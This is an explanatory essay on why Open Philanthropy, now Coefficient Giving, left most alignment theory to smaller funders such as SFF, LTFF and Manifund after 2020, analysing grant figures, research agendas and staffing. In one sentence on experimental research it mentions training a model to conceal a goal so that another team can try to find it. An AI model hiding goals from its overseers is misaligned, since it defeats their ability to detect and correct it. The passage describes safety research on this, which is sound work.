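# Why Open Philanthropy left most alignment theory after 2020 to smaller funders

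## The funders, the research and the question

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Alignment research is the part of that field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Alignment theory is the branch of alignment research that relies more on mathematics and conceptual argument than on experiments. For several years after 2020, much of this theory depended on grants from far smaller funders.

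Alexander Berger, the chief executive, reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its giving to technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. That same year the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended grants to six recipients that work largely on theory. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, $202,000 for James Payor, $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), $244,000 in two parts for the Agent Foundations Field Network, and $276,000 for Timaeus. These awards come to about $1.7 million, roughly a ninetieth of what Open Philanthropy gave to technical AI safety that year, and Timaeus could collect $206,000 of its award only if outside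 donors gave too.

The comparison shows the scale of funding on which many theorists without Open Philanthropy's support were living. It does not measure how much theory Open Philanthropy paid for, since it funded some theorists throughout. Timaeus is the most striking case. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, four individuals with small grant budgets put up the $143,000 that started the group in August 2023. Timaeus has since merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit that aims to do alignment theory at scale. Coefficient Giving has backed it with $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever. Manifund tells this story to raise money for its own programme, and Timaeus is only one of the two teams that formed Resolution, so not all of the growth is Timaeus's. Still, why did the richest funder in the field arrive about three years after the people with small budgets?

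### How Open Philanthropy makes grants

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff look for opportunities, investigate them and recommend grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), its communications director described it as having been primarily "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. Other donors now matter more, and supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that the organisation directed in 2025. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in large part to attract more of them.

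Open Philanthropy's staff and the foundation, Good Ventures, are separate, so a gap in the grant record may mean either that the staff never recommended a grant or that Good Ventures was unwilling to fund that kind of work, as when it withdrew from several areas in 2024.

The staff's method also leaves a lot of room for individual judgement. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that the organisation first picks causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and then looks for the best opportunities within each cause. Staff working on lead poisoning can track blood lead levels and estimate what a dollar buys, but this is mostly impossible for catastrophic risks, so there they set intermediate goals, compare candidates qualitatively and rank them. Nobody can calculate how much a theorem lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. Whether a theorist got money therefore depended on what a few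 program officers (the staff who run grantmaking in an area) believed about the research, and on whether they had time to form an opinion of it.

Outsiders know less about those beliefs than the word "Open" might suggest. The name dates from 2014 and referred partly to the organisation's unusual transparency. Staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice that Coefficient Giving acknowledged in 2025 "didn't scale well" as the organisation grew. It has published no full account of why it funded so little theory, and much of the argument about its motives is based on inference from its grants.

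### How the small funders decide

SFF runs its rounds by a method it calls the S-process. Outside evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn specifies how much he wants to defer to each recommender. Software combines these inputs into proposed amounts, which he can adjust. In 2025, twelve recommenders took part in three panels, and the fund added the panels' recommendations together.

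The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects, from 2017 until it closed in 2026. One fund manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average cleared a threshold, which it put at 2.9 in 2023. Most of the managers worked mainly on research, policy or running organisations and spent only a minority of their working time on grants. This was deliberate, and *Closing the LTFF* describes it as part of the fund's thesis.

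Manifund gives AI safety experts, whom it calls regrantors, budgets of $100,000 or more each and lets them make grants on their own. It encourages grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and can pay recipients within a week. It can veto a grant but expects to defer to the regrantor most of the time.

Under any of these rules, one well-informed enthusiast can do a lot to get a proposal funded. In the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), for example, one panel recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, an organisation that supports research on intelligence across biological, social and artificial systems, while another recommended only $12,000. The fund's total recommendation was the sum of the two, though $994,000 of that was a pledge to match outside donations. Two of the four main-panel recommenders whom SFF named in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research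 Institute, where much of the older alignment theory began. A theorist applying to SFF could therefore expect at least some readers who already knew the subject.

That did not make the small funders a soft touch for theory. In 2023 LTFF managers published invented but representative applications to show where their bar lay, and one of these was an $85,000 grant for a computer science graduate who wanted to move into theory. They placed it below the bar then in force. (The imaginary applicant had already spent one grant on retraining without much to show for it, so the subject may not have been the problem.)

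The smaller funders were not wholly independent of Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) disclosed that about 40% of its money had historically come from Open Philanthropy, which in 2023 was also giving it two dollars for every dollar from other donors. A theorist on an LTFF stipend may well have been supported partly by Good Ventures' money, even though no one at Open Philanthropy had chosen the research.

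### The funders' sizes in 2026

The table shows approximate funding for AI safety of all kinds, including policy work. Several figures are estimates from public grant lists, and some money is counted twice where one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Full-time staff | Outlook for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | 70 | up to $1 billion (disputed) |
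| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | not known | 13 | $350 million |
| SFF | $35 million | 89 | 8 | $20–40 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | not known | 8 | $100 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | 1 | $6 million |
| LTFF | $3 million | not known | 1 | closed |

SFF, Manifund and LTFF together gave around $44 million, about a ninth of Coefficient Giving's total. That figure overstates their share a little, because SFF's round included biosecurity and other causes. Manifund made slightly more grants than appear on Coefficient Giving's public list, though it had one full-time employee and Coefficient Giving had seventy. On these figures, the average grant was near $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving and near $26,000 at Manifund. Someone who wants a year's salary to work on a proof is looking for a small grant like Manifund's.

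The $1 billion in the last column is somewhat doubtful. In March 2026 Berger warned that the organisation's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff could spend their time building new organisations that would absorb more money later. Coefficient Giving would prefer that longer-term growth if it had to choose. EA Funds has launched a successor to LTFF, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million. LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. The OpenAI Foundation made no AI safety grants in 2025 but may give about $250 million in 2026. Much less AI safety funding was available when theorists lacked a large funder.

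### What alignment theorists work on

"Theory" covers research programmes with little in common beyond their reliance on argument, and a funder could reasonably like one and dismiss another.

Agent foundations is the study of idealised agents, which are decision-makers defined by their beliefs, goals and rule for choosing, without specifying how anyone would build them. One question is whether such an agent, if it can rewrite its own code, can prove that the new version will still pursue the same goals. This is difficult because a consistent and sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that trusts only its own proofs therefore has trouble trusting a successor that reasons in the same way.

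Infra-Bayesian learning theory, the speciality of CORAL and its founder Vanessa Kosoy, addresses a defect in the standard account of learning. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over hypotheses that each describe the world completely in probabilities, and the usual guarantees hold only if one of them is right. But the real world is too large for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe fully. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is instead a set of probability distributions, which describes part of the world and leaves the rest open. The agent picks the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set. The research question is what such an agent can guarantee in a world it can never completely model.

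Singular learning theory concerns models in which many settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. Its central formula approximates a quantity called the free energy, which is lower for the solutions that a Bayesian learner favours:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of data points, L is the average error of a solution, and λ measures the solution's effective complexity. In simple statistical models λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much smaller. With little data, the formula favors a crude solution with a low λ. As n grows, the error term dominates, and the favored solution can switch suddenly to a more accurate, more complex one. Timaeus wants to know whether the same mathematics can identify the moments in training when a network's internal structure changes. However, the formula describes an ideal Bayesian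 learner, while real networks learn by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce error), so applying it to them requires separate evidence.

The Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic arguments addresses a more practical-sounding problem. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Could someone instead estimate the probability of disaster from the network's internals, by reasoning that is weaker than a proof but better than a guess?

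Alignment researchers use complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to analyze debate. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, now at Resolution, and two colleagues proposed training AI systems to argue opposing sides before a human judge. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which most researchers believe is far larger than the class of problems whose written solutions the judge could check alone. Real debaters do not play perfectly, so theorists ask whether an honest debater still wins when finding the flaw in a dishonest argument takes more computation than either side has. Even if the honest debater does win, Resolution points out, practical training might never reach the safe equilibrium that the theory describes.

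Most alignment research is experimental rather than theoretical. Researchers take a trained model, or train one for the purpose, and measure what it does. For example, they might teach a model to conceal a goal and see whether a second team can find it. These experiments produce results quickly and study the kind of system that companies deploy. Resolution's founders object that good behaviour in situations researchers control gives no principled reason to expect good behaviour in long, large-scale tasks that they cannot control. In making their case for theory, the founders also acknowledge that they are not trying to prove guarantees for neural networks, that they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, and that no existing theory nonprofit has yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale.

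Theory and experiment also overlap. Timaeus tests its mathematics on neural networks with billions of parameters, whereas an agent foundations researcher may never use one. A funder that supports Timaeus but declines agent foundations work has not changed its view of theory in general.

### Three explanations

The first explanation is that Open Philanthropy had too few people who could find and judge theory grants, and sensibly left them to funders who could make small grants more cheaply. The second is that its staff examined the case for theory and concluded that it was unlikely to help with systems built by deep learning. The third is that its procedures or networks kept it from noticing promising theory that it would have funded, given its own aims.

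All three can be true at once, and they can reinforce one another. A funder that doubts theory has little reason to hire someone who understands it. Without such a person, it will receive fewer good proposals and misjudge some of those it gets, and the meagre results will seem to confirm its doubts. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether staff made a judgement once and never revisited it, or never made one at all.

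## What Open Philanthropy funded in alignment theory from 2020 to 2025

In February 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $7,703,750 over two years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the largest MIRI had received to date (MIRI, 2020). Together with about $1.06 million still to come from an earlier award, this provided $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of what MIRI expected to spend in 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy therefore began the decade as the main backer of the best-known theory group in the field. Its publicly recorded direct grants to theorists over the next few years were much smaller.

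### The grants to MIRI, 2016 to 2020

| Award date | Amount | Period | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | not stated | staff judgement after a review of MIRI's research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | three years | aim of covering about half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | two years | committee vote, with money added in November 2019 |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | two years | committee vote |

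These four grants come to $14.6 million, and more than half of that arrived in the last one.

Open Philanthropy made the first grant, $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in August 2016 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*). It had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research after reviewing it, and turned down a larger option of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It still gave the smaller grant for several reasons. Few people were qualified to judge the work, so its own judgement might be wrong. The money might bring more technical people, and a wider range of approaches, into a tiny field. Some MIRI researchers had just started on an agenda closer to machine learning, which might turn out better. MIRI had also been writing about the problem of aligning AI with human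 values since 2001, when hardly anyone else was. Part of the grant was to thank MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant once, but said it was unlikely to keep renewing in two or three years' time unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

Fourteen months later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more than seven times as much. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* attributes the increase mainly to a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The reviewer was an outside machine learning researcher, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more AI grants by then, and worried less that a large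 one would look like an outsized endorsement. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it skeptical of MIRI's research, but it now had stronger reasons to think the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

Open Philanthropy changed how it set the amount for the next two grants. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that it left the figure to a committee of its own staff and trusted outside advisers. It gave the same explanation for the $7.7 million grant in 2020. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, each member proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, with the option of saving some of it, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals.

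Averaging favours a group that has a few strong admirers. Suppose four of five committee members want to give a group $1 million and the fifth wants to give it $6 million. Averaging gives the group $2 million, while a majority vote would give it $1 million. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to preserve individual judgement. Averaging is closer to the small funders' methods than to a program officer's decision, so the size of the 2020 grant is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy's technical staff had become more favourable to agent foundations.

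Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022, exactly two years after MIRI's last two-year grant was awarded, and handed its work to two grantmaking teams. The timing may be a coincidence, but the committee behind MIRI's two most recent grants was gone at about the time MIRI would have needed another. No new grant to MIRI appears among Open Philanthropy's AI grants for 2022.

All four grants were for general support, which MIRI could spend on its machine learning agenda, summer fellowships or office staff as well as on theory, so $14.6 million is a ceiling on what Open Philanthropy paid for theory at MIRI through these grants. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists only $6,243,750 because Open Philanthropy had arranged for the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo to supply the other $1.46 million. Open Philanthropy later dropped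 that partnership, but other funders covered the gap and MIRI received the full amount. Two smaller sums do not belong in the total. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* reports that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 to help programmers retrain for AI safety. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* records $50,000 that Open Philanthropy sent through MIRI in November 2020 to a separate group that studies strategic questions.

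### The direct grants that followed

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on heuristic arguments, received the clearest theory grants of the following years. Its founder, Paul Christiano, had been one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers in the 2016 review of MIRI, and the most optimistic of them about MIRI's work. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* still listed only two grants to the group. The first was for $265,000 in March 2022. The second was for $1.25 million over two years, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* dates it to November 2022.

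The second grant works out at $625,000 a year, about a seventh of what MIRI had been getting annually. Open Philanthropy may not have thought of these as theory grants. In announcing the first, it described ARC's subject as alignment strategies "that can be adopted by industry today" and scaled to future systems. For the second, it again stressed techniques that could work in existing machine learning systems. Neither description mentions mathematics or heuristic arguments. Open Philanthropy saw ARC as aiming at deep learning from the start, so it could have made both grants without giving up any doubts about theory's relevance to deep learning.

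Some much smaller grants are harder to classify. Open Philanthropy's *University of Illinois AI Alignment Research* reports $80,000 for the research of Ben Levinstein, a professor there, and its *Adam Jermyn Independent AI Alignment Research* reports $19,231 for a researcher working on his own. Open Philanthropy called the first project "research on AI alignment" and the second "technical research", so it is unclear how theoretical either was. Open Philanthropy could, and occasionally did, make grants as small as the one for $19,231, which is well within the range of a Manifund grant.

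By 2025 Open Philanthropy had also listed a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, and larger theory grants followed.

### A count of the database in October 2024

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an October 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rough idea of how large these grants were relative to Open Philanthropy's other technical grants. It is based on a few hours' work with Open Philanthropy's grant database, and sorts the grants in the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" by research topic, excluding policy grants. Open Philanthropy had made about $28 million of technical grants in 2024 up to that point. Evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do, received 68% of the money. All other topics, including interpretability, field-building and theory, shared the remaining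 $9 million or so.

Excluding evaluations, the author counted $62.1 million in funding in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023, and projected $10.8 million for all of 2024, a fall of 83% in two years. If these figures are right, experimental alignment research lost funding too, and doubts about theory cannot explain a decline across so many kinds of work.

The figures may be inaccurate, because the author usually classified a grant by its name alone and warned that there were "definitely errors". Both ARC grants are named "General Support", so classifying them as theory required already knowing what ARC did. The author also divided the research topics into "direct" work, meant to improve safety today, and "investment", which pays off later, and put theory in the first group and evaluations in the second. Agent foundations researchers might not consider their work more immediately useful than evaluations.

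Figures that Open Philanthropy published later suggest a smaller decline. Berger's total for 2024 is $46 million, well above the $28 million visible in October, presumably in part because some grants were made or published in the last months of the year. In Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the technical team estimated that it spent roughly $25 million on better benchmarks for AI agents. That leaves $21 million for all other technical work, which is about twice the projection but still a fall of about 66% since 2022. This is only a rough check, because the funder and the author may have defined "technical" differently, and evaluations can include more than benchmarks for agents.

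### Money that reached theorists through other organisations

The database search also missed most of the indirect routes. One ran through Open Philanthropy's support for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

In 2020 the small funders were adding to what Open Philanthropy gave, and had nowhere near enough money to replace it. LTFF spent $1.4 million on all its subjects that year, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), while Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI alone ran at three times that. EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020) describes a round in which thirteen recipients shared $488,350. Among them were Tushant Jha, who got $40,000 to work on long-term strategy and AI alignment, and Sofia Jativa Vega, who got $7,700 to develop a project on inferring people's mental models from their behaviour. MIRI also announced $100,000 from LTFF that spring, and $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative,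 half of what it had expected.

LTFF then grew, and by the spring of 2021 it hoped to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year. It had asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for $1 million to $1.5 million to help cover the shortfall in its funding. In February 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $7,783,000 for regranting to EA Funds, the parent organisation of LTFF and other funds. Open Philanthropy recorded this grant under effective altruism community growth, so a search of its database for AI grants would not have found it. Such regranting is weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy's own staff thought of theory.

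The second route was MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which gives aspiring researchers seminars and a mentor. Open Philanthropy's database lists four grants for MATS in 2022, totaling about $5.1 million, more than three times what ARC got that year. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* reproduces the text of a May 2025 grant of $23,648,000 over two years, but the site marks this record as having failed its source check, so the figure may be wrong.

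Much of the MATS money paid for work other than theory, because the program covers interpretability and governance as well as alignment. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy credited graduates of MATS and similar programs with contributions to interpretability, evaluations and loss of control, and did not mention theory. But the program is now so large that even a small minority of theorists would account for substantial funding. If a tenth of the 2025 grant supported scholars doing theory, that would be about $1.2 million a year, nearly double ARC's annual grant.

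Some of the apparent decline may also come from a change in how Open Philanthropy categorized its grants for MATS. It filed the 2022 grants under AI risk, but the 2025 grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", its program for training people and building the field. If it had already switched by its May 2024 grant to MATS, the October 2024 count included MATS in the high starting figure but not in the low final one.

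### Agendas that lived on small grants

Neither route gave a theory group the kind of multi-year support MIRI had received. Several research programmes relied on small funders instead. One grant for each shows the rough scale of this funding.

Infra-Bayesian learning theory received $140,000 in 2025 through SFF's grant to CORAL, and singular learning theory received the $143,000 that started Timaeus. In the same SFF round, $258,000 went to John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions. He studies whether different minds that learn about the same world will settle on the same concepts, which would make it easier to find human concepts inside an AI system. The smallest of the four agendas is acausal research, which studies how agents that cannot communicate or affect one another might still coordinate because each can work out how the other decides. A Manifund regrantor gave $30,000 to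 a project on this in June 2025, and the project received another $10,000 in January 2026.

The four main grants add up to $571,000. Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI in 2020 came to that much every seven weeks. Some of the groups had other grants, so these figures are not estimates of each agenda's budget. The grants show that small funders paid for this research, but not that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund it, because a theorist who received $30,000 from Manifund may never have asked anyone else.

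### How the definition of theory changes the share

How much alignment theory Open Philanthropy funded depends on whether "theory" means only agent foundations or anything with a theorem in it. The year 2022 is a good test of how much the definition matters, because both ARC grants fall in that year and the *Brief analysis* gives a total to compare them with, the $62.1 million that Open Philanthropy gave to technical work other than evaluations.

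A narrow definition of alignment theory covers only agent foundations. None of the 2022 grants is clearly for that, so the share is zero. A middle definition adds learning theory and heuristic arguments, and therefore includes ARC. A broad definition also adds complexity theory and the theory of interpretability, which is the attempt to explain what happens inside a trained network. Open Philanthropy made no complexity grant that year, but it gave $562,128 to Northeastern University and $50,000 to the nonprofit FAR AI for interpretability research. Both projects may have been mainly experimental, so counting them in full may overstate the share under the broad definition.

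| Definition | Grants counted in 2022 | Amount | Share of $62.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | none | $0 | 0% |
| Middle | two to ARC | $1,515,000 | 2.4% |
| Broad | two to ARC, two for interpretability | $2,127,128 | 3.4% |

Theory's share of the funding is small under all three definitions. The largest uncertainty comes from a single database entry of $14,459,002, which groups together many alignment projects that work with deep learning systems, funded after a 2021 request for proposals. If a tenth of that money went to learning theory, the middle of the three shares would double, but only to 4.8%.

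The starting date affects the totals more than the definition does. If the count starts in January 2020, it includes the February 2020 grant to MIRI as well as the 2022 grants in the table. The narrow total then rises from zero to $7.7 million, the middle total to $9.2 million and the broad total to $9.8 million. Agent foundations, which had no share before, makes up almost four-fifths of the broad total. Depending on the starting date, the same database can therefore support the claim that Open Philanthropy was the biggest funder of agent foundations in the early 2020s or the claim that it gave agent foundations nothing.

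Award dates exaggerate the drop in funding after 2020, since MIRI was to receive its 2020 grant over two years. Grantees had Open Philanthropy money to spend on theory through 2021, but the amount fell sharply in 2022. Open Philanthropy's retreat from theory is therefore best dated to 2022. It was most pronounced in agent foundations, while theory aimed at neural networks still received some funding, though very little.

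### Missing grants and missing refusals

The database lists nearly everything Open Philanthropy funded. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, it includes the "vast majority" of the organisation's grants, and most entries appear within a few months. The exceptions are rare cases in which publicity could endanger the recipients or make their work much less effective. Under the earlier rules in Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, staff considered case by case whether an approved grant should have a page. A few theory grants could be missing, but secrecy probably didn't affect mathematicians more than people working on policy in hostile countries.

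The larger gap is that the database lists only successful applications. An outsider cannot look up how many theorists applied, how far each application got, or what the staff thought of it. Coefficient Giving reports that it eventually funded over 99.5% of the grants it had conditionally approved, and that in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. Conditional approval comes late in the process, so refusals happen earlier, in an email exchange or a first reading, where they leave no public trace. If Good Ventures was unwilling to pay for some kind of theory, the formal approval stage is the wrong place to look for evidence of it, because staff who knew of such a limit would have had little reason to bring a proposal that far.

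The exception is the 2016 grant to MIRI, for which Open Philanthropy disclosed the larger grant it had considered, its size, and why it decided against it. It wrote at such length because it and others had found MIRI hard to assess, and it thought other donors would want a frank opinion. That same year, Open Philanthropy concluded that it should not aim to share nearly all its reasoning so that outsiders could understand and critique every decision. It published a couple of sentences about each of its later grants to ARC.

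Without a record of refusals, outsiders can't tell why Open Philanthropy didn't fund a particular theorist. If twenty capable theorists had needed money in 2023 and Open Philanthropy had funded none of them, the database would show nothing for any of them, whatever the reason. All twenty might have applied, and a program officer might have read every proposal and found the research unconvincing. Or all twenty proposals might have sat in a queue because nobody had time to read them. Or only two theorists might have applied, while the other eighteen had heard that Open Philanthropy did not fund theory and went straight to LTFF. In the last case, Open Philanthropy's own staff might not have known that those eighteen needed funding.

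## First explanation: limited staff and a division of labour among funders

In the autumn of 2023, theorists seeking funding from Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team had no application form to fill in. The team's head, Ajeya Cotra (2023), wrote in *New roles on my team* that it had not had time to open one. Until a week before she wrote this, she had been the only person working mainly on technical grants.

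Limited staff is therefore the simplest explanation for the missing theory grants. But it doesn't show that funders divided the work sensibly, because an overstretched funder can also neglect research that nobody else is well placed to support.

### Who handled the technical grants

The table follows Cotra's account up to October 2023 and later statements by staff after that.

| Period | People handling technical AI safety grants |
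|---|---|
| From 2015 | Daniel Dewey, with Catherine Olsson by about 2019 |
| About 2020 to 2021 | Nick Beckstead, who managed Dewey, Olsson and half of Asya Bergal's time |
| After the departures of 2021 | Holden Karnofsky for larger grants and Bergal for smaller ones, with nobody in overall charge |
| Late 2022 | Cotra, full-time on emergency grants |
| Late January to September 2023 | Cotra, on a more normal programme |
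| October 2023 | Cotra and Max Nadeau |
| Late 2024 | Peter Favaloro as the new head, with Nadeau and Jake Mendel |
| November 2025 | three grant investigators |

Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left in 2021. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, later turned to other work, and Bergal moved full-time to the capacity-building team. Cotra's emergency grants went to groups that had been counting on money from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

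These dates fit the retreat from theory quite well. The last two-year grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran out in early 2022, when no one person was responsible for deciding what the technical programme did next. By the time Cotra had a normal workload, she had closed most of the old grant programmes, and the technical programme was "pretty close to a fresh slate".

Yet Open Philanthropy made both its grants to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) during the same staff shortage. It made the first when nobody was in overall charge and the second at about the time Cotra was busy with the emergency grants. Its staff already knew ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, as a former adviser. The shortage probably did the most harm to theorists whom nobody at Open Philanthropy already knew.

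Cotra said a well-staffed team would keep up real relationships with the most promising 5–30% of people in its field, hear about most plausible newcomers, seriously consider many of them, and check what its large grants had produced. Her team had "absolutely nowhere near that level of coverage", and had not had time to get to know academics who might work on safety. It could easily have missed a mathematician at a university.

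Other teams were larger than the technical team. The capacity-building team had eight people, and the biosecurity and AI governance teams had five each. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the governance team, explained the technical team's small size in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session with Open Philanthropy staff in October 2023. He said that the first technical grantmakers had left, that Cotra had started hiring soon after she took over, and that few technical people wanted to make grants when they could do research. With more than two weeks left before the application deadline, the technical roles had drawn 53 applicants, about half as many as the governance roles.

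Open Philanthropy's own standards made the shortage worse. Staff in the same session recalled some hiring rounds that ended without a hire, and others that probably would have ended that way without their top few candidates. One of them, Eli Rose, guessed that the bar had been somewhat too high. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that some other nonprofits paid technical researchers more than it was offering, and moderately raised the advertised pay.

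Berger later gave a second reason for the slow growth, which was disappointment with what past technical grants had achieved. In Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, he wrote that spending on technical safety had been "too slow", and attributed this both to that disappointment and to difficulty hiring qualified senior people, without saying how much each mattered. His disappointment was with technical research in general, so it doesn't show that he thought theory was worse than the rest. But it does mean that the staff shortage was partly a result of doubts about the research, and so isn't a wholly separate explanation.

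### The search for a theory specialist

One of the jobs Cotra advertised in 2023 was for a senior grantmaker specialising in a particular subfield, and she gave interpretability and alignment theory as examples. Her mention of theory suggests that she had not ruled it out. But the job could equally have gone to someone who knew nothing about theory, and there is no public sign that Open Philanthropy hired a theorist for it.

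Nadeau, who joined just before the advertisement, had studied the interpretability of image classifiers and language models, according to Open Philanthropy's *Max Nadeau*. In 2024 Cotra decided to focus on tracking AI capabilities. Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outsider with long experience in technical safety to replace her, failed to find one, and gave the job to Favaloro.

Jake Mendel, who arrived in November 2024, thirteen months after the advertisement, was the closest thing to a theorist on the team. He had a Cambridge master's degree in mathematics and had worked on interpretability at Apollo Research, a safety research organisation (Open Philanthropy, *Jake Mendel*). In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) recalled spending most of his time before the move on "wacky theory math ideas". He was the only candidate still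 under consideration when Open Philanthropy offered him the job.

The best evidence that a lack of expertise limited theory funding is a fellow grantmaker's comment on Mendel's post. The colleague thought that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory, because "I don't know those areas nearly as well as Jake does". Mendel had worked on the interpretability and theory sections of the 2025 request for proposals, in which the team acknowledged its limited expertise, and his work brought in better applications. He could also evaluate them faster and was more comfortable arguing for them.

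That last advantage may matter more than it seems. Drawing on two and a half years in Muehlhauser's team, Hazell (2026) explains in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that a grant can look obviously good to a specialist but not to the senior person who has to approve it. Much of a grantmaker's job is to make the case internally. Someone who knew only a little about infra-Bayesian learning theory would find it hard to defend a proposal about it to a busy chief executive, even if they suspected the proposal was good.

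The increase in theory grants after one hire may not be due to the hire alone, because Favaloro had just taken charge and the team's budget roughly tripled at the same time. Mendel and his colleague were also trying to recruit people, so they had a reason to emphasise how much difference one grantmaker can make. Their evidence supports the idea that a knowledgeable person was necessary, but it doesn't show that the same person would have been allowed to fund as much theory in 2022.

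Open Philanthropy's reputation for doubting theory could also have kept away the theorists it needed to judge such work. Under the LessWrong copy of *New roles on my team*, an independent alignment researcher wrote that he felt "helplessness at the idea of applying". His view of the alignment problem was essentially that of MIRI and John Wentworth, and he expected neither Cotra nor Open Philanthropy's leaders to share it. Another commenter wrote that he would "definitely apply" if he didn't think his own research was more important. These are only two people, and only the first comment suggests that the reputation had this effect.

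The team's expertise remained limited. In late 2025 *Technical AI Safety Roles at Open Philanthropy* was still advertising for more specialists. Matt MacDermott, a computer scientist from the safety nonprofit LawZero, joined in January 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Matt MacDermott*, though his short biography there does not mention theory. Mendel now has the title of Senior Program Officer for "Short Timelines Special Projects", according to Coefficient Giving's *Jake Mendel*, so he may no longer spend most of his time on technical research grants.

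### More money with fewer people

Cotra herself reported the figures that fit the staffing explanation least well. She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022, and she had recommended a similar amount by mid-October 2023. Both figures were considerably larger than annual giving in the previous several years, although fewer people were working on these grants. If staff time had directly limited total spending, spending should have fallen.

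(Measured against her total for 2022, ARC's two grants that year come to about 6%, compared with 2.4% of the larger total in the *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. She presumably used a narrower definition of technical grants.)

A small staff can give away more money by making bigger grants to organisations it already knows. Karnofsky did this when he personally handled grants to Redwood Research, a group that does mostly experimental safety research. So spending could rise even while staff were severely short of time, as long as the shortage mainly affected small grants and unfamiliar applicants. Theorists tend to need small grants and to be unfamiliar to the staff.

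But Open Philanthropy also found time for small grants in 2022. Bergal was managing a fellowship for doctoral students and a request for proposals that Beckstead had started before he left, apparently the 2021 request for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems. Reading such proposals takes a lot of staff time, so a lack of staff might explain why nobody launched a similar request for theory afterwards. It does not explain why the 2021 request was about deep learning.

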